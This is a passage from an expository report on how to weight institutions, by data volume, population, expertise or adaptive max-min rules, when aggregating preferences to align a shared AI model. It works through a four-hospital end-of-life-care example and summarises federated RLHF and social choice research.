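Kurz and colleagues describe the square-root result as "knife-edged". When all opinions are independent, the median of a large constituency varies less and tends to be near the centre, so it is often the overall median. This gives large constituencies an advantage, so they need less weight. If constituencies differ from one another even moderately, the advantage soon disappears and the fair weights become roughly proportional. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) also describes Penrose's rule as not robust. In 2004, Andrew Gelman and colleagues examined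 real elections and concluded that weights should grow with about the 0.9 power of the number of voters. For the four hospitals, this gives a setting of about 3.7, much closer to the proportional result than to the square-root one.

Opinions may also be correlated across constituencies. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, find that when voters influence one another weakly, each group's best weight is a shared constant plus a term that grows with the square root of its population. When the influence is strong and pulls all groups the same way, any weights are equally good. *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* (2025) develops ways to estimate such a model from voting data. A council could use the estimated model to calculate its weights, but a new consortium would have few past votes to estimate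 it from.

The hospitals' figures are evidence against independence. Suppose each patient's preferred setting were an independent draw from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The average over 100,000 patients would then typically be within about a hundredth of a point of the true mean, and the four hospitals would want almost exactly the same setting. But the settings they want differ by up to 6 points. Either patients at the same hospital tend to share a view, which favours proportional weights, or the settings reflect the views of staff, in which case it is unclear why the number of patients should determine the weights.

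### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want the model to give each answer with a probability close to the share of people who like it best, rather than average people's preferences. With two answers, a model trained by standard feedback methods without a penalty for drift would always give the more popular one, however narrow its lead.

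Their method does not require data on which group each person belongs to. If 40% of people prefer answer Y to answer X, at most 60% can like X best. So the lowest share of support that answer i gets against any single alternative is an upper limit, uᵢ, on the size of the group that likes i best. The model gives answer i with probability uᵢ / Σ uⱼ.

Suppose the 3 million patients all share their hospital's view and, between any two of the answers at 2, 4, 6 and 8 on the scale, prefer the one closer to that view.

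| Answer | Whose favourite | True share | Upper limit | Probability in the model |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | C | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 4 | B | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 6 | D | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 8 | A | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

D's answer gets almost four times its share. A's patients also prefer 6 to 4, and the method counts them the same as people who like 6 best. Every group still gets at least 77% of its share, because the upper limits add up to 1.3 and 1/1.3 is 0.77.

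No method can recover the shares exactly from comparisons between pairs, because different shares can produce the same results. If half of a population ranks three answers X, Y, Z and the other half ranks them Z, Y, X, every comparison is tied and half the people like X best. Every comparison is also tied if half rank them Y, X, Z and half Z, X, Y, but then nobody likes X best.

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four axioms:

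- Monotonicity: moving an answer up in people's rankings never makes the model less likely to give it.
- Pareto efficiency: the model favours an answer that everyone prefers to another.
- Population-proportional alignment: every group's favourite gets at least some fraction α of the group's share, where α depends on the preferences and 1 is perfect.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with share w that misstates its preferences can't raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2.

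The last limit is loose for small groups. It is 52% for D's patients, who make up 3% of the population. The third axiom also rules out always choosing the answer that beats every other in a majority vote, because the other groups would then get nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore include a parameter that gradually moves the model from proportional answers towards majority ones.

The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a language model with 3 billion parameters. The baseline for the language model was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rate is how often people prefer the trained model's choice of film to a random one, or its answer to the original model's.

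| Task | Proportional method: win rate | Proportional method: α | Standard method: win rate | Standard method: α |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Films (standard method: RLHF) | 0.599 | 0.487 | 0.778 | 0 |
| Favourite colours (DPO) | 0.616 | 0.088 | 0.857 | 0.000 |
| Answers for different levels of expertise (DPO) | 0.761 | 0.143 | 0.770 | 0.132 |
| Answers in different styles (DPO) | 0.840 | 0.501 | 0.848 | 0.379 |

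Proportionality involved a large trade-off for films and colours. In the colour test, which used 1,000 simulated people, the worst-treated group still got only 9% of its share. The methods differed much less on expertise and style, which Kim and colleagues attribute largely to noise from using another language model to classify which group each answer suited.

A more basic problem for the hospitals is that the "population" is the people who made the comparisons. If A supplies 60% of the records, the method treats A's view as the view of about 60% of the population, which again weights the hospitals by data volume. Before using the method, the consortium would have to sample comparisons in proportion to the number of people affected. It would also have to accept that two identical patients could receive opposite advice by chance, which is harder to defend for end-of-life care than for films.

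### Whether a hospital speaks for its patients

Weighting by population gives C more than half the weight because of its 1.6 million people, but C's preferred setting may come from comparisons that a few dozen doctors made. If the patients disagree with those doctors, counting the patients adds weight to a view they reject. Kurz and colleagues explicitly leave such problems aside and assume that each representative shares the median voter's preference.

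Barberà and Jackson's formula can account for how reliably an institution's vote follows the majority of its members. They point out that a large country whose dictator votes without regard to the population should get less weight than a small country with a responsive representative. Suppose a hospital votes with the majority of its patients with probability q, however large the majority is. The surplus its vote indicates is then multiplied by 2q − 1. If C follows its patients' majority 75% of the time and the other hospitals always do, C's proportional weight falls from 0.53 to 0.36. If C follows the majority only half the time, its weight should be zero, because its vote gives no information about what its patients want.

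Even a faithful bloc vote can hide a large minority. Suppose everyone at A, B and D supports a proposal, and C's patients oppose it by 55% to 45%. Then 2.12 million people are in favour and 880,000 are against. With proportional weights, C has 53% of the vote and defeats the proposal. The 720,000 supporters at C outnumber all the patients of A and D together, yet they add to C's weight against the proposal. With square-root weights, C has 40% of the vote and the proposal passes. If C instead split its vote 55–45, proportional weights would give the same result as a referendum.

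Splitting votes doesn't help a minority that is outnumbered across the whole consortium. In *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, Abizadeh argues that majority rule leaves members of persistent minorities with less power than others, even though everyone has one vote. A religious minority spread across all four hospitals could lose every decision about end-of-life care. A model that let patients state their own wishes would help its members more than a change in any hospital's weight.

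It is even less safe to assume that a firm speaks for the people it affects. A company with a hundred million users answers mainly to its owners, and weighting by users would give those owners a very large say. For hospitals, the most direct remedy is to ask patients. If preferences have a standard deviation of 3 points, a random sample of 1,000 patients would estimate the average preference of a hospital's patients to within about 0.2 points. The sample would miss patients who are unconscious or too ill to answer, so the hospital would also need to ask relatives or consult patients' earlier recorded wishes.

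## Weighting by expertise

Weighting by expertise gives an institution more say if it is right more often. For yes-or-no questions with a true answer, there is a proof of exactly how much more say it should get. On prognosis questions whose answers can be checked, hospital A is right 80% of the time, B 60%, C 70% and D 90%. Hospital D therefore gets the largest weight, although it gets the smallest when hospitals are weighted by data volume or by population.

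### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first result of this kind in 1785. *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) states it for an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is better. Each voter picks the better option with the same probability p, independently of the others. Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above one half, with the probability approaching 1, and less likely to be right if p is below one half.

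If each voter independently has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of three voters is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven 92% of the time. If each voter's chance is 40%, a majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

Equal votes can be justified when voters are equally accurate, but other rules can do better when accuracy varies. Shapley and Grofman give an example with two voters who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right 87.7% of the time, which is worse than following one of the best two. If the best two decide whenever they agree, and the other three break ties, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

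### The best weights for a yes-or-no question

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the best rule for voters of unequal ability. Each vote gets the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

which is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. The proof compares how likely the votes would be under each possible answer. Suppose the question is whether a patient will be alive after 90 days if intensive treatment continues. Hospitals A, B and C say yes, D says no, and the two outcomes seemed equally likely beforehand.

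1. If the true answer is yes, then A, B and C are right and D is wrong. The probability of these votes is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0336.
2. If the true answer is no, the probability is 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.0216.
3. The votes therefore favour yes by 14 to 9. The 14 is the product of the odds of A, B and C (4 × 1.5 × 2.33), and the 9 is D's odds.
4. Comparing two products gives the same result as comparing the sums of their logarithms, so the best rule adds up log-odds on each side.

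With natural logarithms, the weights are 1.39 for A, 0.41 for B, 0.85 for C and 2.20 for D. As shares of the total, they are 0.29, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.45. The consortium therefore follows D unless A, B and C all disagree with it. This rule is right 91.2% of the time, compared with 90% for D alone and 85% for equal votes with a coin toss to break ties.

A hospital that is right half the time gets no weight, and one that is right less often gets a negative weight, so a yes vote from it counts as evidence for no. Each weight depends only on the hospital's own accuracy, so the others don't change when a new hospital joins. If one answer is more likely from the start, Shapley and Grofman would raise the majority needed for the other answer and keep the weights the same.

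The formula treats the accuracies as known, but a consortium has to estimate them. If D's 90% accuracy was measured on 50 questions, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%, and its weight from 1.3 to 3.1.

### Why these weights do not fit the treatment setting

Applying the same shares to the hospitals' preferred settings gives

0.29 × 8 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.45 × 6 = 5.7

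The theorem doesn't support this result, even though it looks as reasonable as the 6.3, 5.0 and 3.5 from the other schemes. Nitzan and Paroush assume a group with "identical objectives", whose members differ only in how well they identify the best way to achieve them. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, adds that a decision must be capable of being correct or incorrect. The hospitals, however, have different objectives. A hospital can be excellent at predicting who will die within 90 days and still have no special insight into how much discomfort an extra month of life is worth.

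Suppose C trains its doctors in prognosis and its score rises from 70% to 90%. The shared setting would fall from 5.7 to 4.9, even though nobody has changed their mind about how to treat dying patients.

The formula applies to yes-or-no answers, so it would be wrong even if there were a correct setting. For numerical estimates, *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) weights each person in inverse proportion to the variance of their errors, provided the errors are independent and have no systematic bias. Someone whose typical error is half as large gets four times the weight.

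Factual accuracy can still matter indirectly. Hospital A may want a setting of 8 partly because its doctors overestimate how many patients survive. That is a good reason to show them the survival figures before they state a preference. Once they know the figures, their earlier error is no longer a reason to give their preference less weight.

### Separating facts from values

A consortium can use expertise where it is relevant by splitting each decision into two parts, estimating the patient's chance of survival and choosing how high that chance must be to continue treatment. For example, setting s could mean that the model recommends continuing intensive treatment if the patient's chance of surviving 90 days is above (100 − 10s)%. Hospital A, which wants a setting of 8, would continue if the chance is above 20%, while Hospital C, which wants 2, would require more than 80%.

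The factual part is the chance of survival. In the case above, the votes favoured survival by 14 to 9, which is a 61% chance. The value part is how high that chance has to be, which the hospitals can settle with any of the other weighting schemes.

| Weights for the value part | Setting | Chance of survival required | Recommendation at 61% |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Volume of data | 6.3 | 37% | Continue treatment |
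| One vote per institution | 5.0 | 50% | Continue treatment |
| People served | 3.5 | 65% | Comfort care |

D's accuracy strongly affects the 61%, but gives D no extra say over the required chance. The table also shows that agreeing on the facts does not settle the disagreement about weights.

Steingrüber and Baum describe a similar division of labour for AI alignment in general. Somebody has to identify the reasons that bear on a decision, judge how strong each one is, and combine them. Experts could take some of these steps and the public others, or the public could list the reasons and experts add any that are missing.

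The split can produce recommendations that most hospitals would have rejected on their own. On its own prediction, A would estimate an 80% chance of survival and continue treatment. C would estimate 70% and D 10%, both too low for them to continue, and B would estimate 60%, exactly its borderline. Only A clearly favours treatment, yet the model recommends it when the hospitals have equal votes on values. Theorists call such a conflict the discursive dilemma. It disappears here if the hospitals trust the pooled estimate of 61% more than their own, because A, B and D would then all continue.

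Other difficulties are harder to remove:

- **The choice of question.** Some hospitals may care less about survival than about whether patients can go home or recognise their families. Deciding which predictions to test is partly a value judgement, and it can change which hospital counts as the expert.
- **Mixed concepts.** Whether a treatment is "futile" depends on its likely effects and on which effects are worth having. Doctors who disagree about the word may disagree about either.
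- **Missing information in preference records.** A doctor who prefers to continue treatment may think the chance of survival is 30% and require 20%, or think it is 90% and require 80%. Both doctors pick the same answer, so the consortium can't separate their beliefs from their values afterwards. It has to ask for predictions separately.
- **Predictions that come true because doctors act on them.** D's 90% could partly reflect deaths that followed its own decisions to withdraw treatment. Testing hospitals on patients treated elsewhere would reduce the problem.

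### Cooke's method

Yes-or-no predictions also leave out how sure each hospital is. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that uses this information, called the Classical Model. Researchers have applied it to nuclear safety, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. As Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe it, experts answer the questions of interest and also a set of calibration questions, whose true answers they don't know but the analysts will. The weights come from the calibration questions:

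1. For each question, an expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third.
2. The analyst scores the expert's statistical accuracy. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the four intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.
3. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower.
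4. The weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.
5. The analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for each question of interest.

Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, give the formula for statistical accuracy:

1 − F(2n Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ))

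Here n is the number of questions, sⱼ is the share of true values that fell in interval j, pⱼ is the expected share, and F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. If there are ten questions and the true values fall into an expert's four intervals 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, the expert scores 0.68. An expert whose counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3 was far too confident and scores 0.002. Nane and Cooke warn that with so few questions the formula can detect only large differences between experts, though such differences are common.

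Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 49 studies involving 530 experts. They set the performance weights using about 80% of the calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since average statistical accuracy was slightly lower (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights).

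In the same data, most of the benefit for single-number predictions seems to come from asking experts for ranges. Averaging the experts' middle estimates produced typical errors 1.65 times as large as those from performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. Performance weights therefore improved on equal weights by a factor of only about 1.13. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle estimates averaged 533, while the true number was 200. The combined distributions had medians close to 200 with either set of weights.

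Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, explains that averaging experts' single-number estimates works badly because a few experts make enormous errors, often enough that adding more experts makes the average worse. Larger panels do help when experts give probability distributions.

Some of this evidence is disputed, and Cooke has co-written much of it. Colson and Cooke describe an early test by Robert Clemen in which performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in one analysis and none in a larger one. Colson and Cooke reply that these tests, which removed one question at a time, were biased against performance weights. In their own test, performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies.

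Another concern is that the best experts might just have been lucky. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten that of the typical shuffled panel in about half of the 49 studies. It did in 42. The researchers estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

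Even when skill is real, the weights can change greatly with the choice of calibration questions. For a 2018 study of ice sheets that used 16 such questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights with every possible set of 13 of them. Eight of the 20 experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight had weights that ranged from 0 to 1. A consortium that used so few questions could give a hospital all the weight one year and none the next.

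Scores also depend on the choice of questions. In the ice-sheet study, Nane and Cooke found that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, while differences between experts explained under 2%. A hospital's score on heart failure may therefore be a poor guide to its judgement about cancer.

When the scores are uncertain, modest weights are safer than extreme ones. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* proves that if every weight lies between an equal share and the ideal share, the weighted average is at least as accurate as a plain average. This holds for numerical estimates with independent, unbiased errors. It can hold even when the weights rank the experts in the wrong order.

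### When hospitals make the same mistakes

The jury theorem and the log-odds weights both assume that voters err independently. A secret ballot doesn't ensure this. As *Jury Theorems* points out, people who never discuss a case may still rely on the same evidence, training and methods. Two hospitals that use the same misleading scan will probably both be wrong.

In the earlier example, A, B and C all predicted that the patient would survive. Suppose they had all used the same risk calculator, which is right 80% of the time. Their three votes would count as one piece of evidence, with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of survival. Combining these with D's odds of 9 to 1 against survival would give a 31% chance of survival instead of 61%. The model would recommend comfort care under all three schemes in the table above.

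Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose errors are correlated, finding each group's best rule and accuracy, and then applying log-odds weights to the groups. They also show that the best rule can be strange when errors are negatively correlated. In one example, at least one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the group should do the opposite of what they recommend.

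For numerical estimates, Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that correlated sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the formula for J equally accurate experts whose correlation with one another is ρ:

n = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between experts in 40 panels, based on where the true values fell in the experts' distributions. With that correlation, four hospitals count as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of hospitals would count as more than 2.6. Broomell and Budescu cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, which would reduce four hospitals to about 1.2. That figure may be too low if part of the correlation comes from doctors correctly recognising the same patients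 as very ill, since the formula is about shared errors.

*Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* proves that even when members' errors are correlated, expertise weights beat a plain average if the more accurate members share less error with the rest of the group. But agreement among members is a poor substitute for a test of their accuracy, since Cooke found that it did not predict how well a panel performed.

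### Whether there are moral experts

So far, expertise has counted only in judging the facts. If some people are better at judging values, the consortium could weight those judgments by expertise too.

Peter Singer defended the possibility of moral expertise in a 1972 article, *Moral Experts*. He argued that reaching a sound moral conclusion takes relevant information, clear concepts and careful reasoning. Some people have more training in these skills and more time to use them, so their conclusions are more likely to be sound. The argument doesn't require experts to have a special moral sense or to be right every time. A hospital with a good ethics team, for example, may well notice a contradiction in its policy that another hospital misses.

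It is difficult to identify the experts. Cooke's method needs questions with known answers, and nobody knows how much suffering a month of life is worth. Training does not identify them either, because ethicists with similar training disagree about end-of-life care. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's.

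Where experts have no track record, Shapley and Grofman suggest that the experts could rate one another. For values, this would probably reward agreement, because A has little reason to rate C's judgement highly when C wants the opposite. Shapley and Grofman also suggest defining the correct choice as the one the majority of an infinitely large population would make. A consortium could then test hospitals on how well they predict what patients want. This skill is useful, but it makes a hospital a good representative of its patients rather than a moral expert.

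### From knowing better to deciding

John Stuart Mill thought superior judgement justified extra votes. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he proposed giving almost every adult a vote and educated people more than one. He used occupation as rough evidence of ability, but wanted to let poor people earn extra votes by passing an examination. He also insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to override everyone else. Log-odds weights would break that limit, because hospitals A and D would have 0.74 of the weight while serving a sixth of the people.

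David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) contains the best-known reply to this kind of argument: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even if D's ethicists have better judgement than C's, it doesn't follow that they may decide how C's patients die, unless better judgement entitles people to rule. Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. He also warns that an educated group may have biases that outweigh its knowledge.

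Someone could ask the same question of a majority. Estlund answers that a democratic procedure can have authority if it tends to do better than chance and all reasonable people could accept its justification. His objection is much less damaging to weighting by expertise on factual questions. Hospitals that disagree about ethics can still agree in advance to trust whoever predicts survival best, and they can check how accurate the predictions were.

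Steingrüber and Baum examine the same dispute in AI alignment, between researchers who want to consult moral experts and those who want to consult the people affected. They think neither approach is likely to be enough on its own. A supporter of democracy might use the jury theorem to argue that large groups make better moral decisions. But the theorem can also support relying on a panel of experts, and it assumes that moral questions have correct answers, which many supporters of democracy doubt to begin with.

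Experts could also assign each moral theory a probability of being right and choose the action with the highest expected value across all the theories. The hospitals would then argue about the probabilities instead of the weights. Or experts could make it easy for people to use a different model, so that nobody has to live by the experts' values. Democratic procedures need a defence too, because a free and equal vote already assumes that people should count equally.

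### What patients know

Patients can claim expertise that hospitals lack. Someone who has spent months on a ventilator knows what it is like in a way that a doctor who has only watched cannot. This matters because healthy people often misjudge life with an illness. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, more than half of the interviewees with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent, although most outsiders would expect otherwise.

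Part of this knowledge belongs in the factual half of the decision. Patients can describe how much pain a treatment causes, how people adapt, and what they can still enjoy. Their evidence has gaps, because those who died cannot be interviewed and survivors may remember the treatment more favorably. One person's experience may also be a poor guide to another's. A consortium should therefore collect many accounts, including those of relatives who cared for patients until they died.

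A patient's right to refuse treatment doesn't depend on knowing more than the doctors, since a newly diagnosed patient with no experience of the illness has the same right. Estlund's question also applies to experienced patients. A person who has lived on a ventilator can tell others what to expect, but is no more entitled than Hospital D to choose for them.

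## Adjusting the weights to help the worst-served institution

The four schemes fix each hospital's weight before training starts. A coordinator can instead adjust the weights during training by repeatedly checking how well the current model fits each hospital and giving more weight to the hospitals it fits badly. A hospital's weight can therefore rise or fall from one round to the next.

### Maximising the minimum

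The simplest rule of this kind picks the model whose worst-served institution does best. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) introduced this rule to federated training because developers seldom know what mix of cases a model will handle in use, and a model that suits one mix may do badly on another. The paper proves that, for some mixes, the standard method remains at a disadvantage however much data the sites collect.

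The remedy is to train for the worst possible mix. As *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) writes it, the aim is to find the model θ that achieves

min_θ max_λ Σ λᵢ Rᵢ(θ)

Here Rᵢ is the model's error on site i's cases, and λ can be any set of weights that sum to 1. For a given model, the worst λ puts all the weight on the site with the largest error. Training therefore minimizes the largest error.

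For the four hospitals, this gives a setting of 5.0, which is 3 points from A and C and 1 point from B and D. Any other setting would be further from either A or C. The weights that produce this result are 0.5 each for A and C and zero for B and D. Neither A nor C can keep all the weight, because the model would move towards it and the other would become the worst served. *MPO* (2025) makes the same connection for language models, where maximising the lowest reward is equivalent to maximising a weighted sum of rewards under the least favourable weights.

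Equal votes also give 5.0, but only because the four preferences are symmetric. If B asked for 3 instead of 4, the plain average would fall to 4.75 and the max-min setting would stay at 5.0.

According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), the original algorithm is feasible when a few sites each hold many records. This condition fits a hospital consortium much better than a network of phones.

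### Between the average and the minimum

A rule that ignores B and D completely is hard to defend to B and D. *Stochastic Client Selection for Federated Learning with Volatile Clients* (2020) calls the max-min principle possibly "too rigid" and describes a more flexible alternative from 2019, q-fair federated learning. It minimises

Σ pₖ Fₖ^(q+1) / (q + 1)

where pₖ is site k's ordinary weight and Fₖ is the model's error there. Taking the derivative shows that each site's ordinary weight is in effect multiplied by Fₖ^q, so a site with a larger error counts for more. The table starts from volume weights and measures error by squared distance.

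| q | Setting | A | B | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (volume weights) | 6.3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| No limit (max-min) | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The extra weight for C comes mostly from B and D at first, because the model already fits them fairly well. Even at q = 1, D has almost no weight left.

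Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, proposed a similar family for combining reward scores, known as alpha aggregation:

Agg(r) = (1/α) log( (1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ) )

The formula gives the plain average at α = 0. Its result approaches the lowest score as α falls towards minus infinity, and the highest as α rises towards infinity. A contributor i with score rᵢ has an effective weight of exp(α rᵢ) / Σ exp(α rⱼ). If two hospitals score an answer at 0.9 and 0.6, their weights are 0.43 and 0.57 at α = −1, and 0.05 and 0.95 at α = −10. At α = +10 the weights swap, and the hospital that scored the answer higher gets 0.95.

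Park and colleagues justify the family with axioms from social choice theory. One is the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some benefit from a better-off party to a worse-off one should not make the outcome worse. Only zero and negative values of α satisfy this principle, since a positive α rewards inequality.

Later methods differ in when they intervene and how strongly. *FedGA* (2025) uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to time the adjustment, and guarantees that the worst-performing site gets more than an equal share of the weight and the best-performing site less. *FAIRVAR* (Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt, 2025) reduces the spread between sites by penalizing variance. *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers* (2025) controls the balance with a single constant. It performed slightly worse than federated averaging over the first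 1,000 rounds. The researchers' laptop could not run more, so their prediction that the method would catch up later is untested.

*FeDABoost* (2025), by contrast, gives more weight to better-performing sites when it merges the models. It helps weak sites by making their local training focus on difficult cases. This approach makes sense when a site's model is poor because training went badly, but it would not help a hospital whose preferences differ from everyone else's.

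Some sites also miss rounds. *FedPCD* (2026) describes several methods that reuse an absent site's past updates. These methods cover more sites, but the old updates may no longer suit the current model.

### Max-min training for language models

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the max-min rule to training from human feedback. They prove that a single reward model must leave some groups with a worse language model than they could have had, and that the minimum loss grows as a group becomes smaller and more distinctive. Their method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences and trains a reward model for each group. At every step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model using only that group's reward model.

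GPT-4 simulated the annotators in three tests on a 7-billion-parameter model. When one group had ten times as many members as the other, ordinary training gave the smaller group answers that beat the original model's only 45% to 46% of the time. Max-min training raised this to between 56% and 60%. The larger group's results also improved slightly. The tests used only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points mean little, but the smaller group's gain was consistent.

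Max-min training can fully satisfy every group only if their preferences are compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the annotators wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced reviews that were positive but too long, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. It could not do the same for two institutions if one wanted a model's setting at 2 and the other wanted it at 8.

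### Weights based on past scores

The max-min rule discards every score except the lowest. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF*, replaced the single α of alpha aggregation with a weight for each contributor, based on how well the model has served that contributor so far. They developed the rule further in *APPA* (2026). Each country counts as one contributor, or, in part of the later work, each US demographic group. A round of the 2026 version runs like this:

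1. The language model answers a batch of survey questions, and the server sends the answers to every contributor.
2. Each contributor scores the answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they match its own preferences, and returns only the scores.
3. The server measures how unequal the scores are. For each question it divides their standard deviation by their mean to get the coefficient of variation, CoV, and it averages 1 / (1 + CoV²) over all questions. This fairness index is 1 when everyone gives the same score.
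4. If the index is at least 0.99, the server takes the plain average. Otherwise it calculates a weight for each contributor g from its past score h_g:

   α_g = exp((1 − h_g) / T) / Σ exp((1 − h_j) / T)

The temperature T, set at 0.1, controls how strongly the weights favour low scorers. The server then combines the current scores r_g into log( (1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g) ), and the training algorithm uses this combined score to update the language model. Finally, the server updates each past score to 80% of its old value plus 20% of the contributor's latest average.

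Suppose two hospitals have past scores of 0.9 and 0.6, which fall short of 1 by 0.1 and 0.4. Dividing these shortfalls by a temperature of 0.1 gives 1 and 4, and the exponentials are 2.7 and 54.6. The weights are about 0.05 and 0.95, the same as in alpha aggregation at α = −10 and close to the minimum rule. At a temperature of 1, they would be 0.43 and 0.57. The weights are also much closer to equal when the past scores are similar. At the original temperature, scores of 0.86 and 0.84 give weights of 0.45 and 0.55.

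The formula in step 4 also depends slightly on the current scores. If two hospitals have equal past scores, the one that scores the current answer higher gets slightly more influence, which is the opposite of what the minimum rule does. With dozens of contributors, each α_g is small, and the formula behaves almost like an ordinary weighted average.

The threshold matters more. It was 0.9 in the 2025 version. Two hospitals with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 have a fairness index of 0.96, which is above that threshold, so the 2025 rule would have given their scores equal weight. The later rule gives the worse-served hospital 95% of the weight.

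The gradual update in step 6 keeps the weights from swinging. Suppose the four hospitals start at the volume-weighted setting of 6.3 and score the model at 1 minus a tenth of their distance from it. Suppose also that the model moves all the way to the new weighted average each round. If the weights used only the latest scores, C's low score would pull the setting down to 2.6, and A's low score would then push it up to 7.7. With the 80–20 update, the setting goes from 2.6 to 3.6, 4.5 and 4.9, and settles at 5.0. A real language model moves much less in one round, so the risk of swinging is smaller than this example suggests.

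### What the two studies found

Srewa and colleagues' 2025 experiments used Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, and 2,554 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys. In one task the model predicted what share of people would choose each answer, and in the other it ranked the answers by popularity. The prompts asked about "a typical group" without naming a country, so a single response had to suit every country.

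In the prediction task, the adaptive rule and the plain average gave nearly identical results when training used Wasserstein distance or cosine similarity, two common measures of fit. This is probably because the fairness index on these measures was already 0.98 and 0.97 before training from feedback began, so the threshold for using the adaptive weights would rarely have been met. In the ranking task, with the Borda score as the reward, the adaptive rule had the best average across countries, at 0.61 compared with 0.58 for plain averaging and 0.53 for the minimum rule. But plain averaging did better for the worst-served country, scoring 0.47 compared with 0.45 for the adaptive rule.

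The 2026 experiments are a better test because the higher threshold leaves the adaptive weights on for longer. They added OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with answers by demographic group, and two more language models, Llama (3 billion parameters) and Qwen (0.6 billion). Each cell gives the average score across contributors, then the worst-served contributor's score.

| Task | Model | Plain average | Minimum | Adaptive weights |
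|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Countries, predicting shares | Gemma | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| | Llama | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
| | Qwen | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| Countries, ranking | Gemma | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| | Llama | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| | Qwen | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
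| US groups, predicting shares | Gemma | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| | Llama | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |
| US groups, ranking | Gemma | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
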